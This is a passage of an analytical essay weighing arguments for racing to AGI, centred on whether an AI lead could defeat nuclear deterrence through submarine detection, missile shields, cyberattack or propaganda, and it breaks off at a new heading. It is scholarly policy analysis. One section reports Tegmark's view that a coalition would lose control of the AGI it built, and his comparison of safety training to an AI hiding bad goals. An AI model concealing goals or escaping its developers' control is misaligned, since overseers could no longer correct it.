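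China's leaders can apply Amodei's reasoning to their own deterrent. He doubts the deterrent protecting the democracies, but anything that could find American submarines could probably find Chinese ones, and China has far fewer. A Chinese official could therefore conclude that it was too risky to let the United States build AGI first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely. Amodei says in a footnote that disagreements about whether the deterrent still works could destabilise nuclear strategy.

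A third danger is that the coalition might misuse its own power. The magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" picture in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and objects to his giving such a technology to the American military. Amodei does worry that a democratic government could turn AI weapons on its own citizens, because so few people are needed to operate them. He compares the democracies' AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it, and he wants a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

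Amodei replies that restraint would not remove the dangers. He thinks authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in the democracies stopped, and that an agreement to stop could not be enforced. If so, refusing to race means accepting the danger of a dictatorship while escaping little of the danger from uncontrolled AI. But if he is wrong about what China would do, racing creates much of the danger he wants to avoid. Precaution cannot settle the choice without estimates of how China would respond and how much safety a slower pace would add.

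Part of his case does not depend on nuclear deterrence failing. He imagines several great powers, each with its own powerful AI, that cannot conquer one another but can repress their own people indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thinks this is worth preventing even if no country takes over the world. Denying China chips would directly limit the AI available to its police, whether or not its nuclear deterrent still worked.

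Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. He says that AI resets geopolitics as nuclear weapons did, "but potentially even more so". He proposes that coalition members share chips, keep them from adversaries and defend one another, while each keeps full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it doesn't, the coalition would be best placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain repressive. This goal doesn't require disarming anyone, since the West followed a policy of containment against a nuclear-armed Soviet Union for four decades.

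But he also says a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. That comparison makes AI superiority sound much more complete, but it doesn't account for nuclear deterrence, because the swordsmen had no nuclear weapons.

The two armies in the comparison are also more than four centuries apart, so military technology would have to advance well over a hundred times faster than normal to open such a gap in three years. In a 2024 passage that North quotes, Amodei expected biology to advance roughly ten times faster than normal, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, a three-year lag would amount to about 30 years of normal progress, which is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of the gap in the Gulf War. Biology may be a poor guide to weapons, but Amodei gives no other reason to expect a gap of centuries.

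His views on AI that improves AI have changed too. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he thought the effect would probably be smaller than people imagined, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. By January 2026 he believed that the process had begun and could give the leader a "runaway advantage". Such an advantage would make it more important to come first. It would also make the disarming premise somewhat more plausible, since a rival that keeps falling further behind has less chance to invent countermeasures. But the premise still depends on how hard it is to find submarines, and his new view is not evidence about that.

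### Why does Anthropic want a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the most detailed version of the plan and depends least on defeating nuclear weapons. It describes two possible worlds. In one, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster.

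Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mainly on computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese labs nevertheless stay close by smuggling chips, renting datacenters abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic wants the United States to close these loopholes and promote exports of American AI. Both policies would be profitable for Anthropic, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors and widen the market for its products. That is a reason to check its figures.

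It gives four main reasons for wanting the lead:

- Powerful AI could automate repression, which until now has depended on human enforcers. China could also export the technology to other autocracies.
- AI will affect the military balance. The Chinese army already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a government could put a new capability into the field within weeks.
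- The countries that build the best AI will shape the rules for using it.
- A close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year.

None of these reasons depends on AI being able to defeat nuclear deterrence. A government can use AI to watch its citizens whether or not anyone can find its nuclear-armed submarines, and setting technical rules or testing models before release doesn't depend on finding them either. The military argument comes closest to relying on the premise, but it is about drones, hacking and the general balance of power. Anthropic mentions nuclear weapons only among the things people might misuse AI to build.

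Two of its claims could be read more ambitiously. Anthropic says an overwhelming American lead would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". If the aggression is an attack on Taiwan, better drones and cyberdefences could make the attack more likely to fail, even if China kept all its nuclear weapons. Anthropic also says democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. That is plausible for a trade deal or an agreement on AI safety. It would be much less plausible for a demand that the Chinese Communist Party give up power, but Anthropic doesn't propose such a demand.

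Anthropic also expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" in which neither side wins once and for all. A successful disarming strike would end the contest, or come very close to ending it, so Anthropic has given up the idea that makes Aschenbrenner's race so urgent. This makes a lead less valuable, because a country that is 18 months ahead in 2028 has to win again in 2029, and its rival will eventually have everything it had. Anthropic answers that the lead would give time to set rules and would reinforce itself, because better AI attracts allies and talent and helps to build even better AI.

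That answer raises the nuclear problem again, because Anthropic expects a lead in AI to produce a widening lead across all the technologies that matter for national security. If that lead kept widening for long enough, it might threaten China's nuclear forces even if nobody in Washington had planned it. The ability to disarm China would then be a possible result of the strategy instead of one of its assumptions, and Chinese planners would have to prepare for it either way.

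### What if the coalition cannot control what it builds?

The physicist Max Tegmark raised a more basic objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, soon after Amodei's first essay appeared. He calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, so a coalition that won the race would lose control of the AGI it built. In his view, this would make it a suicide race in which it matters little who comes first.

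He thinks most work on AI safety has trained models not to say bad things, when it should keep them from having bad goals. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI. He argues that companies cannot use trade secrecy as an excuse, because a company that lost the race would still rather have its competitor control the winning AI than have that AI escape.

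If Tegmark is right, the disarming premise could be true and still give the democracies no reason to race. An AI that could locate every submarine in the ocean would be little use to a government that couldn't control it. The objection is also more serious for the ambitious version of the entente. AI that can defeat a nuclear power within months probably has to be far more capable than AI that improves drones and cyberdefences, and more capable AI is likely to be harder to control. A coalition that settled for subnuclear dominance might be able to stop at a safer level of capability.

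Tegmark proposes that the United States and China instead build "tool AI", meaning AI that its developers have shown to be controllable. In the discussion after his essay, he imagined both countries steadily improving their tools while mutual assured destruction continued, so that neither had a reason to try to conquer the other.

This alternative depends on nuclear deterrence, which might not survive. A perfectly obedient tool could still help a navy design submarine detectors. The disarming strike that Pimpale considers depends on AI making military hardware ten times cheaper, which wouldn't require AI to escape anyone's control. Tegmark's world would be safer from rogue AI, but it would need further protection against a disarming strike.

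The best reply to Tegmark is that a lead gives the coalition time to work on safety. Amodei agrees that AI may be dangerous and hard to control, but he doesn't think disaster is inevitable or even probable. A coalition that is two years ahead can delay a model for six months of safety work without losing its lead, which a coalition two months ahead could not do. If less careful developers would otherwise build the same thing, a lead makes a safe outcome more likely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models for the risk of losing control, among other dangers, and that the government be able to block their release.

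This is a good reply if a year or two of extra work could solve the problem of control, which Tegmark doubts, and if the coalition uses the extra time for safety. Its own companies compete with one another, and a company that paused might lose its customers to an American rival long before any Chinese lab caught up. Amodei wants common rules to prevent this, but he wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation that his plan requires. Without them, the coalition would have no obligation to use its lead for safety.

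| Text | Claim about nuclear forces | How far the conclusion depends on defeating them |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | None about rivals' forces | Not at all for defence; possibly for making the lead permanent if a nuclear rival refuses the bargain |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | AI might defeat the democracies' deterrent, or the deterrent might hold | Partly; the precautionary argument needs a serious chance of defeat, but the argument from repression does not |
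| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) | AI may matter even more than nuclear weapons did; nothing about rivals' forces | Very little; the coalition could contain and outcompete a rival that kept its weapons |
| Anthropic, *2028* (May 2026) | Nuclear weapons appear only as something that people might misuse AI to build | Not at all |
| Tegmark, *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) | In the later discussion, he expected mutual assured destruction to continue if both sides built only controllable AI | Not at all for his objection; his alternative needs deterrence to survive |

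## Which routes to dominance do racing arguments invoke besides disarming nuclear rivals?

Amodei wants "robust military superiority," which could mean either of two kinds of dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. A strategic monopoly would upend the nuclear balance and give the leading state control over the fate of every rival, including nuclear powers.

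Their examples of subnuclear weapons are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Their examples of weapons that could bring a monopoly mostly find or stop a rival's nuclear forces: sensors that make the ocean transparent, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and a missile shield. This leaves out the possibility that a state could gain control over a nuclear rival while all of the rival's warheads still work.

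Some routes to dominance in racing arguments can give control over a nuclear rival only after a disarming strike. Others give power but not control. Takeover by surveillance and propaganda would bypass nuclear weapons, if it is possible at all.

| Route | What the leader gains | Relation to a rival's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial explosion | A far larger economy | Power short of control |
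| AI that builds better AI | A lead that widens | Power short of control, unless it opens another route |
| Autonomous weapons | Victory on the battlefield | Can conquer a nuclear rival only if something disarms it |
| Cyberattack on a whole society | The ability to wreck a country's infrastructure | Power short of control |
| New weapons of mass destruction | Another way to kill a population | Can give control only if something disarms the rival |
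| Surveillance and propaganda | A compliant government in the rival's capital | Goes around them |

### What would growth of 30 percent a year buy?

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) explains how the robot-driven industrial explosion that Aschenbrenner expects could come about. The number of human workers limits growth today. If machines could do all the same work for less, a country could use its output to build more of them, and the limit would disappear.

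Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 30 percent a year and the other at 3 percent. After ten years the first is 13.8 times its original size and the second is 1.34 times, so the leader is about ten times as large as its rival. The ratio doubles roughly every three years. But if the rival copies the robots after three years and then grows at 30 percent too, the leader stays about twice as large.

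Economists disagree about whether anything like this will happen. Negele and colleagues cite both a 2024 forecast by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only 1.1 to 1.6 percent to output over a decade and forecasts of growth well above 10 percent a year.

The White House has taken up the idea anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest, and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

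Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output buys more artificial workers. The essay models each economy as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting size, t is time and k is the same for every economy.

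Suppose a leader's output starts at twice its rival's. By the time the rival's output has grown by two-thirds, the leader's has grown fivefold and is six times as large. By the time the rival's has doubled, the leader's is infinite under the formula. Real economies would hit limits long before that, but the example shows how a modest lead could become an enormous one.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc. America produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks the leader would need more than half of world output. America might get there, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If America's output relative to everyone else's rose eightfold, from one-third to eight-thirds, its share would be about 70 percent. America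 and its allies together already have more than half.

Forethought's essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought finds the most convincing objection to be that lagging countries can copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and a superintelligent system might end up teaching German workers to build robots in German factories.

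A commenter on the copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted to the online forum LessWrong thinks even a small nation with a head start could outgrow everyone else once AI does all the sensitive research, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The commenter argues that no human employee would then know enough to leak the research, and no human spy could get a job in the lab.

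That proviso matters a great deal when the rival has nuclear weapons, and Forethought sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Even if they didn't, the leader's added wealth would not give it control. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, a much wider gap than ten years of 30 percent annual growth would open between equal economies. Yet, as Fearon points out, the United States has gained no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons. China could resist in the same way even if it had only 1 percent of world output.

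A critic of this classification could object that an economy of that size would buy things nobody has ever used against North Korea, such as thousands of interceptors for every missile. Even if it did, it would be the interceptors that defeated the rival, so the argument would again depend on the disarming premise.

Another argument is that the leader could make other countries dependent on its AI. Negele and colleagues describe a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access to their systems and on what terms. Nuclear weapons do little to counter this, because no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over losing access to an AI system. Control over access would give the leader leverage over countries with no advanced AI of their own. China builds its own models, so it has much less to fear from losing access to American ones.

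### Would the lead widen by itself?

In most technologies, a lead shrinks as competitors copy the leader, but Amodei fears that AI which improves AI could keep the leader ahead. In January 2026 he thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most extreme form of this belief, in which AI development reaches a "phase change" and the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

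The economist Tobias Sytsma has worked out when this might happen. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled a leader and a follower that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap tends to close as the follower catches up, but three kinds of feedback can widen it:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research.
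- In a "development flywheel", wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI, and better AI gets more use.
- In a reinvestment loop, the leader spends its extra income on more hardware.

The flywheel might need only weak feedback to widen the gap. If hardware is plentiful and there is no intelligence explosion, the gap widens when βρ > λₓλ_z, where β is how strongly use improves the AI, ρ is how strongly better AI increases use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. For example, if both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, βρ must exceed 0.04, so β and ρ need to be only slightly above 0.2 each. In practice, a shortage of chips usually limits the flywheel early on.

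Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of the 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those runs included an intelligence explosion.

These proportions are not probabilities, because they depend on the range from which Sytsma randomly drew the strength of AI self-improvement, which nobody knows. Five-eighths of that range corresponds to an intelligence explosion, which implies about 2,500 runs with an explosion and about 1,500 without one. The hundredfold gap appeared in 78 percent of the runs with an explosion and about 5 percent of the rest. In the model, extreme economic dominance is therefore quite likely if AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, and unlikely otherwise.

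Even the runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. A nuclear power that was falling behind could use those years to build more submarines and hide more launchers, but it would have trouble stopping the leader by economic means. Sytsma modeled a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer and then tries to restrict the leader's chips and infrastructure. During an intelligence explosion, even the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap only 12 percent of the time. The model doesn't include armies or alliances, so it can't predict what a desperate follower would do next.

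*Against racing to AGI* suggests that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI but not over one whose AI is only slightly behind. A lead therefore has to be large relative to the AI the rival has at the time, and the rival will be improving too.

A widening lead in AI can't coerce anyone until the leader turns it into something else, such as money, weapons or influence, so the lead by itself gives the leader power but not control. If the lead kept growing, the leader might eventually be able to threaten the rival's nuclear-armed submarines too, but that argument still assumes the leader can disarm its rival, only later.

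### Which new weapons could a nuclear rival answer?

Amodei imagines a possibly "unbeatable army" of millions or billions of armed drones, steered by onboard AI and coordinated across the world by a more powerful AI. Fearon mentions that smaller drone forces have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow the Russian advance.

He doubts, however, that AGI would generally favour the attacker once both sides had it. Better sensors and aim make it more dangerous to cross open ground, which attackers have to do. Even a brilliant design for a swarm is also no use until a country has built the factories and trained its forces to use it. Negele and colleagues add that "wonderweapons" have been rare in history, and report that critics of the comparison with the Gulf War blame Iraq's defeat partly on poor training, command and morale.

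Even an unbeatable drone army could conquer a nuclear power only if something had already disarmed it, because a government about to lose its capital has little reason to hold back its warheads. In his best reply, a footnote, Amodei wonders whether a democracy would really use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, which might seem worse than a conventional attack but less terrible than a nuclear one. His doubt is reasonable if the swarm is taking a remote island but much less reasonable if it is over Washington, and an attacker that guessed wrong could lose its own cities.

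A cyberattack on a whole society would not require the attacker to occupy any territory. The attacker could cut off power, water, payments and communications all at once and offer to restore them in return for concessions. Amodei thinks the country with the most powerful AI might be able to break into any computer system in the world, regardless of the usual balance between attack and defence.

Hendrycks and colleagues rightly class such a weapon as subnuclear, because a country without electricity can still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea. Fearon argues that each side already holds the other's people hostage, and that new ways to harm a population from a distance only add to this. The United States warned in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a severe enough non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure.

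This classification is weakest when the damage is gradual or deniable. A government whose banks had stopped working might hesitate to retaliate by killing millions of people, particularly if it wasn't sure who was responsible. An attacker could exploit that hesitation to win concessions, but it would have to stop before the victim decided its survival was in danger, without knowing exactly where that point was. Some of the same skills might also help the attacker break into nuclear command systems, which would make the attack an attempt to disarm the victim.

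New weapons of mass destruction would be even less useful for controlling a nuclear rival. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests these could include mosquito-sized drones that carry poison, and diseases that spread silently and then kill on command. He also expects new weapons with a thousand times the destructive power of existing ones. But existing warheads can destroy Beijing or New York, so a leader would gain very little from being able to destroy them a thousand times over. It could use its new weapons to dictate terms only if the rival could no longer retaliate.

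A silent disease is the hardest case for this argument, because the victims might never learn who had released it. The attacker would still be taking an enormous risk. If only one country had AI that could design such a disease, it would be suspected immediately, and submarine crews who had sailed before the disease spread would be healthy and armed. Aschenbrenner suggests that the disease could target an ethnic group, but Fearon thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system would probably make such a weapon hard to get right.

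### Could surveillance and propaganda take over a nuclear power?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that an attacker might win over or replace the people who control the victim's nuclear weapons. Most replies to the racing argument assume that the attacker has to defeat or deter those people.

Amodei begins with what a dictator could do at home. AI that could break into any computer could also read and understand the world's electronic communications, and find disloyal groups before they grew. Propaganda could become far more personal, because an AI companion that had known someone for years could shape all their opinions. He thinks powerful versions could essentially brainwash many people, or even most. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out how best to combine these tools.

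Amodei doesn't explain step by step how this would give an attacker control of a foreign country. One possibility is that the attacker reads the private messages of politicians, generals and newspaper editors to learn whom it can blackmail or flatter. Over several years, it could change what voters believe and whom they trust. A sympathetic government could then come to power legally and take control of the country's nuclear submarines. The warheads would still work, but the new president would not want to fire them at the country that helped him win.

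This route bypasses nuclear weapons because deterrence protects a country only if it notices an attack, knows who is responsible and still wants to retaliate. A slow enough takeover might never meet those conditions. No government would start a nuclear war over a slanted news feed, and by the time the danger was obvious, the leaders who would order retaliation might already side with the attacker. More submarines or better-hidden launchers would not help. Fearon admits that if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, he isn't sure what anyone could do about it, or whether nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems.

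But the tools Amodei describes are much more powerful at home than abroad. A dictator with a list of dissidents can send the police to arrest them, but a foreign government with the same list has no police in the country and has to rely on persuasion and blackmail. Persuasion by AI companion also requires people to use the attacker's product for years. Democracies are more exposed to this kind of influence because they are more open. China already blocks many foreign websites and apps, so an American lead in AI would not easily give America such influence there.

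Fearon thinks the idea of getting huge majorities to believe whatever AGI's master wants is "fanciful". He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media has done. If he is right, an attacker could use propaganda to weaken a country, and perhaps to stop it from helping its allies, but not to make it obey. A bitterly divided nuclear power might be more dangerous to its enemies than a united one.

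Amodei's evidence is that some people have developed delusions after talking to chatbots and others have formed romantic attachments to them. These cases show that AI can affect some individuals very strongly, but not that anyone can choose the direction of the effect, let alone move a whole electorate the same way against opposition from domestic politicians and other people's AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "super-persuasion" among possible non-violent ways to gain a decisive advantage, but as a question for research.

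### Has a nuclear-armed government ever fallen this way?

No foreign influence operation has clearly given one country control over a nuclear-armed state. Countries have tried many times to change foreign governments, but mostly in countries without nuclear weapons.

*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses Lindsey O'Rourke's history of American attempts at regime change. She counted 64 covert attempts between 1947 and 1989, of which only 39 percent replaced the targeted leader. The United States did best against weak democracies that were already its allies. One of her case studies is Ukraine, which remained under Soviet rule until 1991. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

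O'Rourke also found that in the decade after successful operations, the new governments were no less likely to get into a military dispute with the United States than governments the United States had left alone. They didn't vote with it more often at the United Nations. An attacker that installs a friendly leader therefore can't count on obedience, because the new leader has to deal with the same neighbours and public as the old one.

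Influence on elections has worked more often, but on a smaller scale. Levin, in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, counted 117 attempts by the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) between 1946 and 2000. On average they raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percent, enough to change a close result. He thinks American help gave Vojislav Koštunica his outright victory over Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia in 2000.

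Levin found that open interventions worked significantly better than secret ones. In Yugoslavia, for example, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Milošević lost. This finding counts against Amodei's scenario, which depends on the victim not realising what is happening.

Some of these elections took place in countries with nuclear weapons. According to LSE's review of Levin's later book, his case studies include the 2016 American election and the 1992 Israeli election. Before the Israeli vote, the United States withheld loan guarantees from Yitzhak Shamir's government, which then lost to Yitzhak Rabin. Israel's nuclear weapons, which it has never officially acknowledged, were irrelevant. So outside pressure may have helped to replace the government of a nuclear-armed country at least once. But Israel was a friendly democracy that depended on American aid, and Rabin's government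 still answered to Israeli voters.

The best example of economic superiority as a route to dominance is the collapse of the Soviet Union. America had the larger and more productive economy throughout the Cold War, and the comparison helped persuade Soviet leaders that they needed reform. But the collapse took more than four decades, and America didn't control its timing or what came next, which depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to loosen the system and on Soviet republics' decisions to leave.

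Nuclear weapons also don't protect a government from its own military. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and its army overthrew the elected government in October 1999. The coup supports Amodei's point that a nuclear-armed government can fall without its weapons being useful at any stage, but it doesn't show that a foreign power could bring about such a fall.

People carried out all of these operations, and they could not hold a separate conversation with every voter. AI could, so past operations may be a poor guide to how well influence will work in the future. They are a better guide to what successful influence can achieve, because even with better propaganda, the attacker would still have to keep the new government obedient. That would require persuading the new leaders and their public indefinitely, without anybody exposing it.

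If AI did become that persuasive, democracies would have reason to fear it, but not obviously a reason to race. Fearon argues that racing for God-like powers makes little sense because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

Amodei answers that only comparably powerful AI could defend people against these tools. That is a good reason not to fall far behind, but a country can have comparable AI without coming first. Nor does a government need to win the race to forbid companies under a rival's control from selling AI companions to its citizens.

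## How likely is it that a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear power?

Every route to control over a nuclear rival, except slow persuasion, depends on disarming it first. Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, has given the most detailed argument that AI could make this possible. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and doesn't assume superintelligence. AI can do almost all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China is well ahead of the other.

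In his view, the high cost of a disarming attack has protected nuclear forces more than physical limits have. An attacker would need huge numbers of satellites and underwater drones to find submarines and mobile launchers, and a missile shield to stop whatever survived. No country can afford enough of these today. He predicts that costs would fall tenfold if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork. He also thinks more accurate weapons would weaken the taboo against a nuclear strike, because they could carry smaller warheads, which might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

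### What would a tenfold cut in costs buy?

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles, so building a shield is a losing strategy. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only ten cents per dollar of missiles, and it makes sense to keep building the shield.

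The example goes further than the forecast. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale's article predicts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut gives a $1 million interceptor, which only makes the contest even. (His longer essay sometimes speaks of "orders of magnitude", but its assessment of missile defence also relies on a cut of roughly ten times.)

The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile, but Pimpale himself reports that each of America's 44 interceptors hits about 55 percent of the time. At that rate, if the misses are independent, a defender needs six interceptors for a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead.

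Most interceptors in orbit would also be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. The share within reach at any moment is the absentee ratio, the central concept in FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a study of the space-based part of America's planned missile shield. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. The same interceptors could stop another missile launched from somewhere else, but a rival could launch many missiles together from one place.

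These figures give the following costs for stopping one $1 million missile:

| Price of an interceptor | One needed | Six needed | 1,600 needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $60 million | $16 billion |
| $1 million | $1 million | $6 million | $1.6 billion |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $160 million |

On these numbers, the missile shield is good value only if interceptors become a hundred times cheaper and the leader needs just a few per incoming missile.

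Pimpale reasonably replies that the shield only has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike. If the strike destroys 99 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival must spend $100 million on 100 more missiles for one more to survive. That is close to the $160 million in the bottom right of the table. If the strike destroys 99.9 percent, each extra survivor costs the rival $1 billion, and the leader easily wins the spending contest. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At 1,600 per missile, they could handle about 60 missiles at once, and he expects a few dozen to survive the strike. He thinks a shield against an intact arsenal is probably still implausible.

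Cheap interceptors help much more after a strike that destroys nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons than after a mediocre one, so disarming a nuclear power still depends mostly on finding its submarines.

Pimpale's evidence on whether the tenfold cut in costs is plausible comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales take 21 or 22 percent, and production and launch services take 31 to 51 percent. If AI made all research, administration and sales free, costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production and launch costs, which include materials, welding and assembly.

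Pimpale answers that suppliers' prices also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That makes a large price cut believable for specialised components made in small numbers. A factory making 100,000 identical interceptors already spreads its research costs across all of them, so AI would save less there. Pimpale admits that mass production depends on practical know-how that AI may not be able to automate, and he calls the cost reduction the "central uncertainty" in his case for missile defence.

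OpenAI's February paper examines the disarmament premise in terms of scientific progress rather than cost, using a scenario in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster. Its one example of how AI might help find submarines involves superconductors, which are exceptionally good at detecting the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull but need extreme cold. AI is starting to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

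The worry predates the AGI debate. Gottemoeller (2021) argued that ubiquitous sensors, combined with large-scale data analysis, were already making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find.

OpenAI cites both Microsoft's goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry into 25 and a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could even slow science down by making flawed theories more useful. It concludes that nobody can quantify the effect yet. AI has become much better at science since February, which makes some acceleration more likely, but most of its famous results are in mathematics, which doesn't require experiments at sea.

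### Why might a nuclear force survive?

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that AI would help an attacker. It could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and search more satellite images than human analysts could look at. But the attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers at nearly the same moment, so getting much better at destroying any one of them isn't enough.

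In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects nuclear-armed submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because algorithms can extract only so much from data full of background noise, jamming and decoys. He also argues that new sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home. Russia and China keep their submarines in protected waters near their own coasts, where they can use sensors, mines and aircraft against any attack submarines sent to find them. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send into those waters, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

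Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced listening offers a real improvement, though an incremental one. This contradicts Pimpale, who has a lot of confidence in satellites.

Neither study fully addresses the racing argument, however. Sanchez writes about the near term. Stefanick's forecast covers the 2030s, but he expects both sides' sensors to improve in parallel, which wouldn't happen if one side had a large lead in AI. Such a lead would weaken his second reason more than his first. Ocean noise is the same for everyone, but home waters protect a submarine much less if the intruder's technology is decades ahead.

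Lalwani draws on Thomas MacDonald, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for ways to protect mobile launchers, such as putting nets over roads and building decoy vehicles. If a country with 100 launchers builds 900 convincing decoys, an attacker has 1,000 targets to track and perhaps to hit. China has about 600 warheads in total, so it would run out if it tried to hit them all. The defending country doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to use these countermeasures, which is a large part of why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold.

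They cite Laura Grego's work on missile defence, where the attacker also has cheap options, including decoys, large salvos and attacks from unexpected directions. Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending roughly $3.5 trillion over 20 years, or $175 billion a year, on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A tenfold cut would reduce the cost to $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford, but the system would still only be a shield against North Korea. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could deliver its weapons by other means.

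Edward Geist of RAND makes the strongest claim. According to Fearon, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that combining all the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be intractable, meaning no possible computer could do it in a useful time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and I think he is right to be cautious, because a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the particular case an attacker faces.

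A disarming strike requires nearly perfect information about where the defender's nuclear weapons are, and Geist points out that the defender can use AI to design better deceptions.

A cyberattack can't be rehearsed on its real target either, because trying out malware on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war. The attacker has to practise on a model of the network, which is only as accurate as its spies' information. Even if the malware works, a submarine crew with sealed orders may still retaliate. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that claim would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons while relying on a system that had never been tested in a real attack.

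### Could the leader build faster than its rival can adapt?

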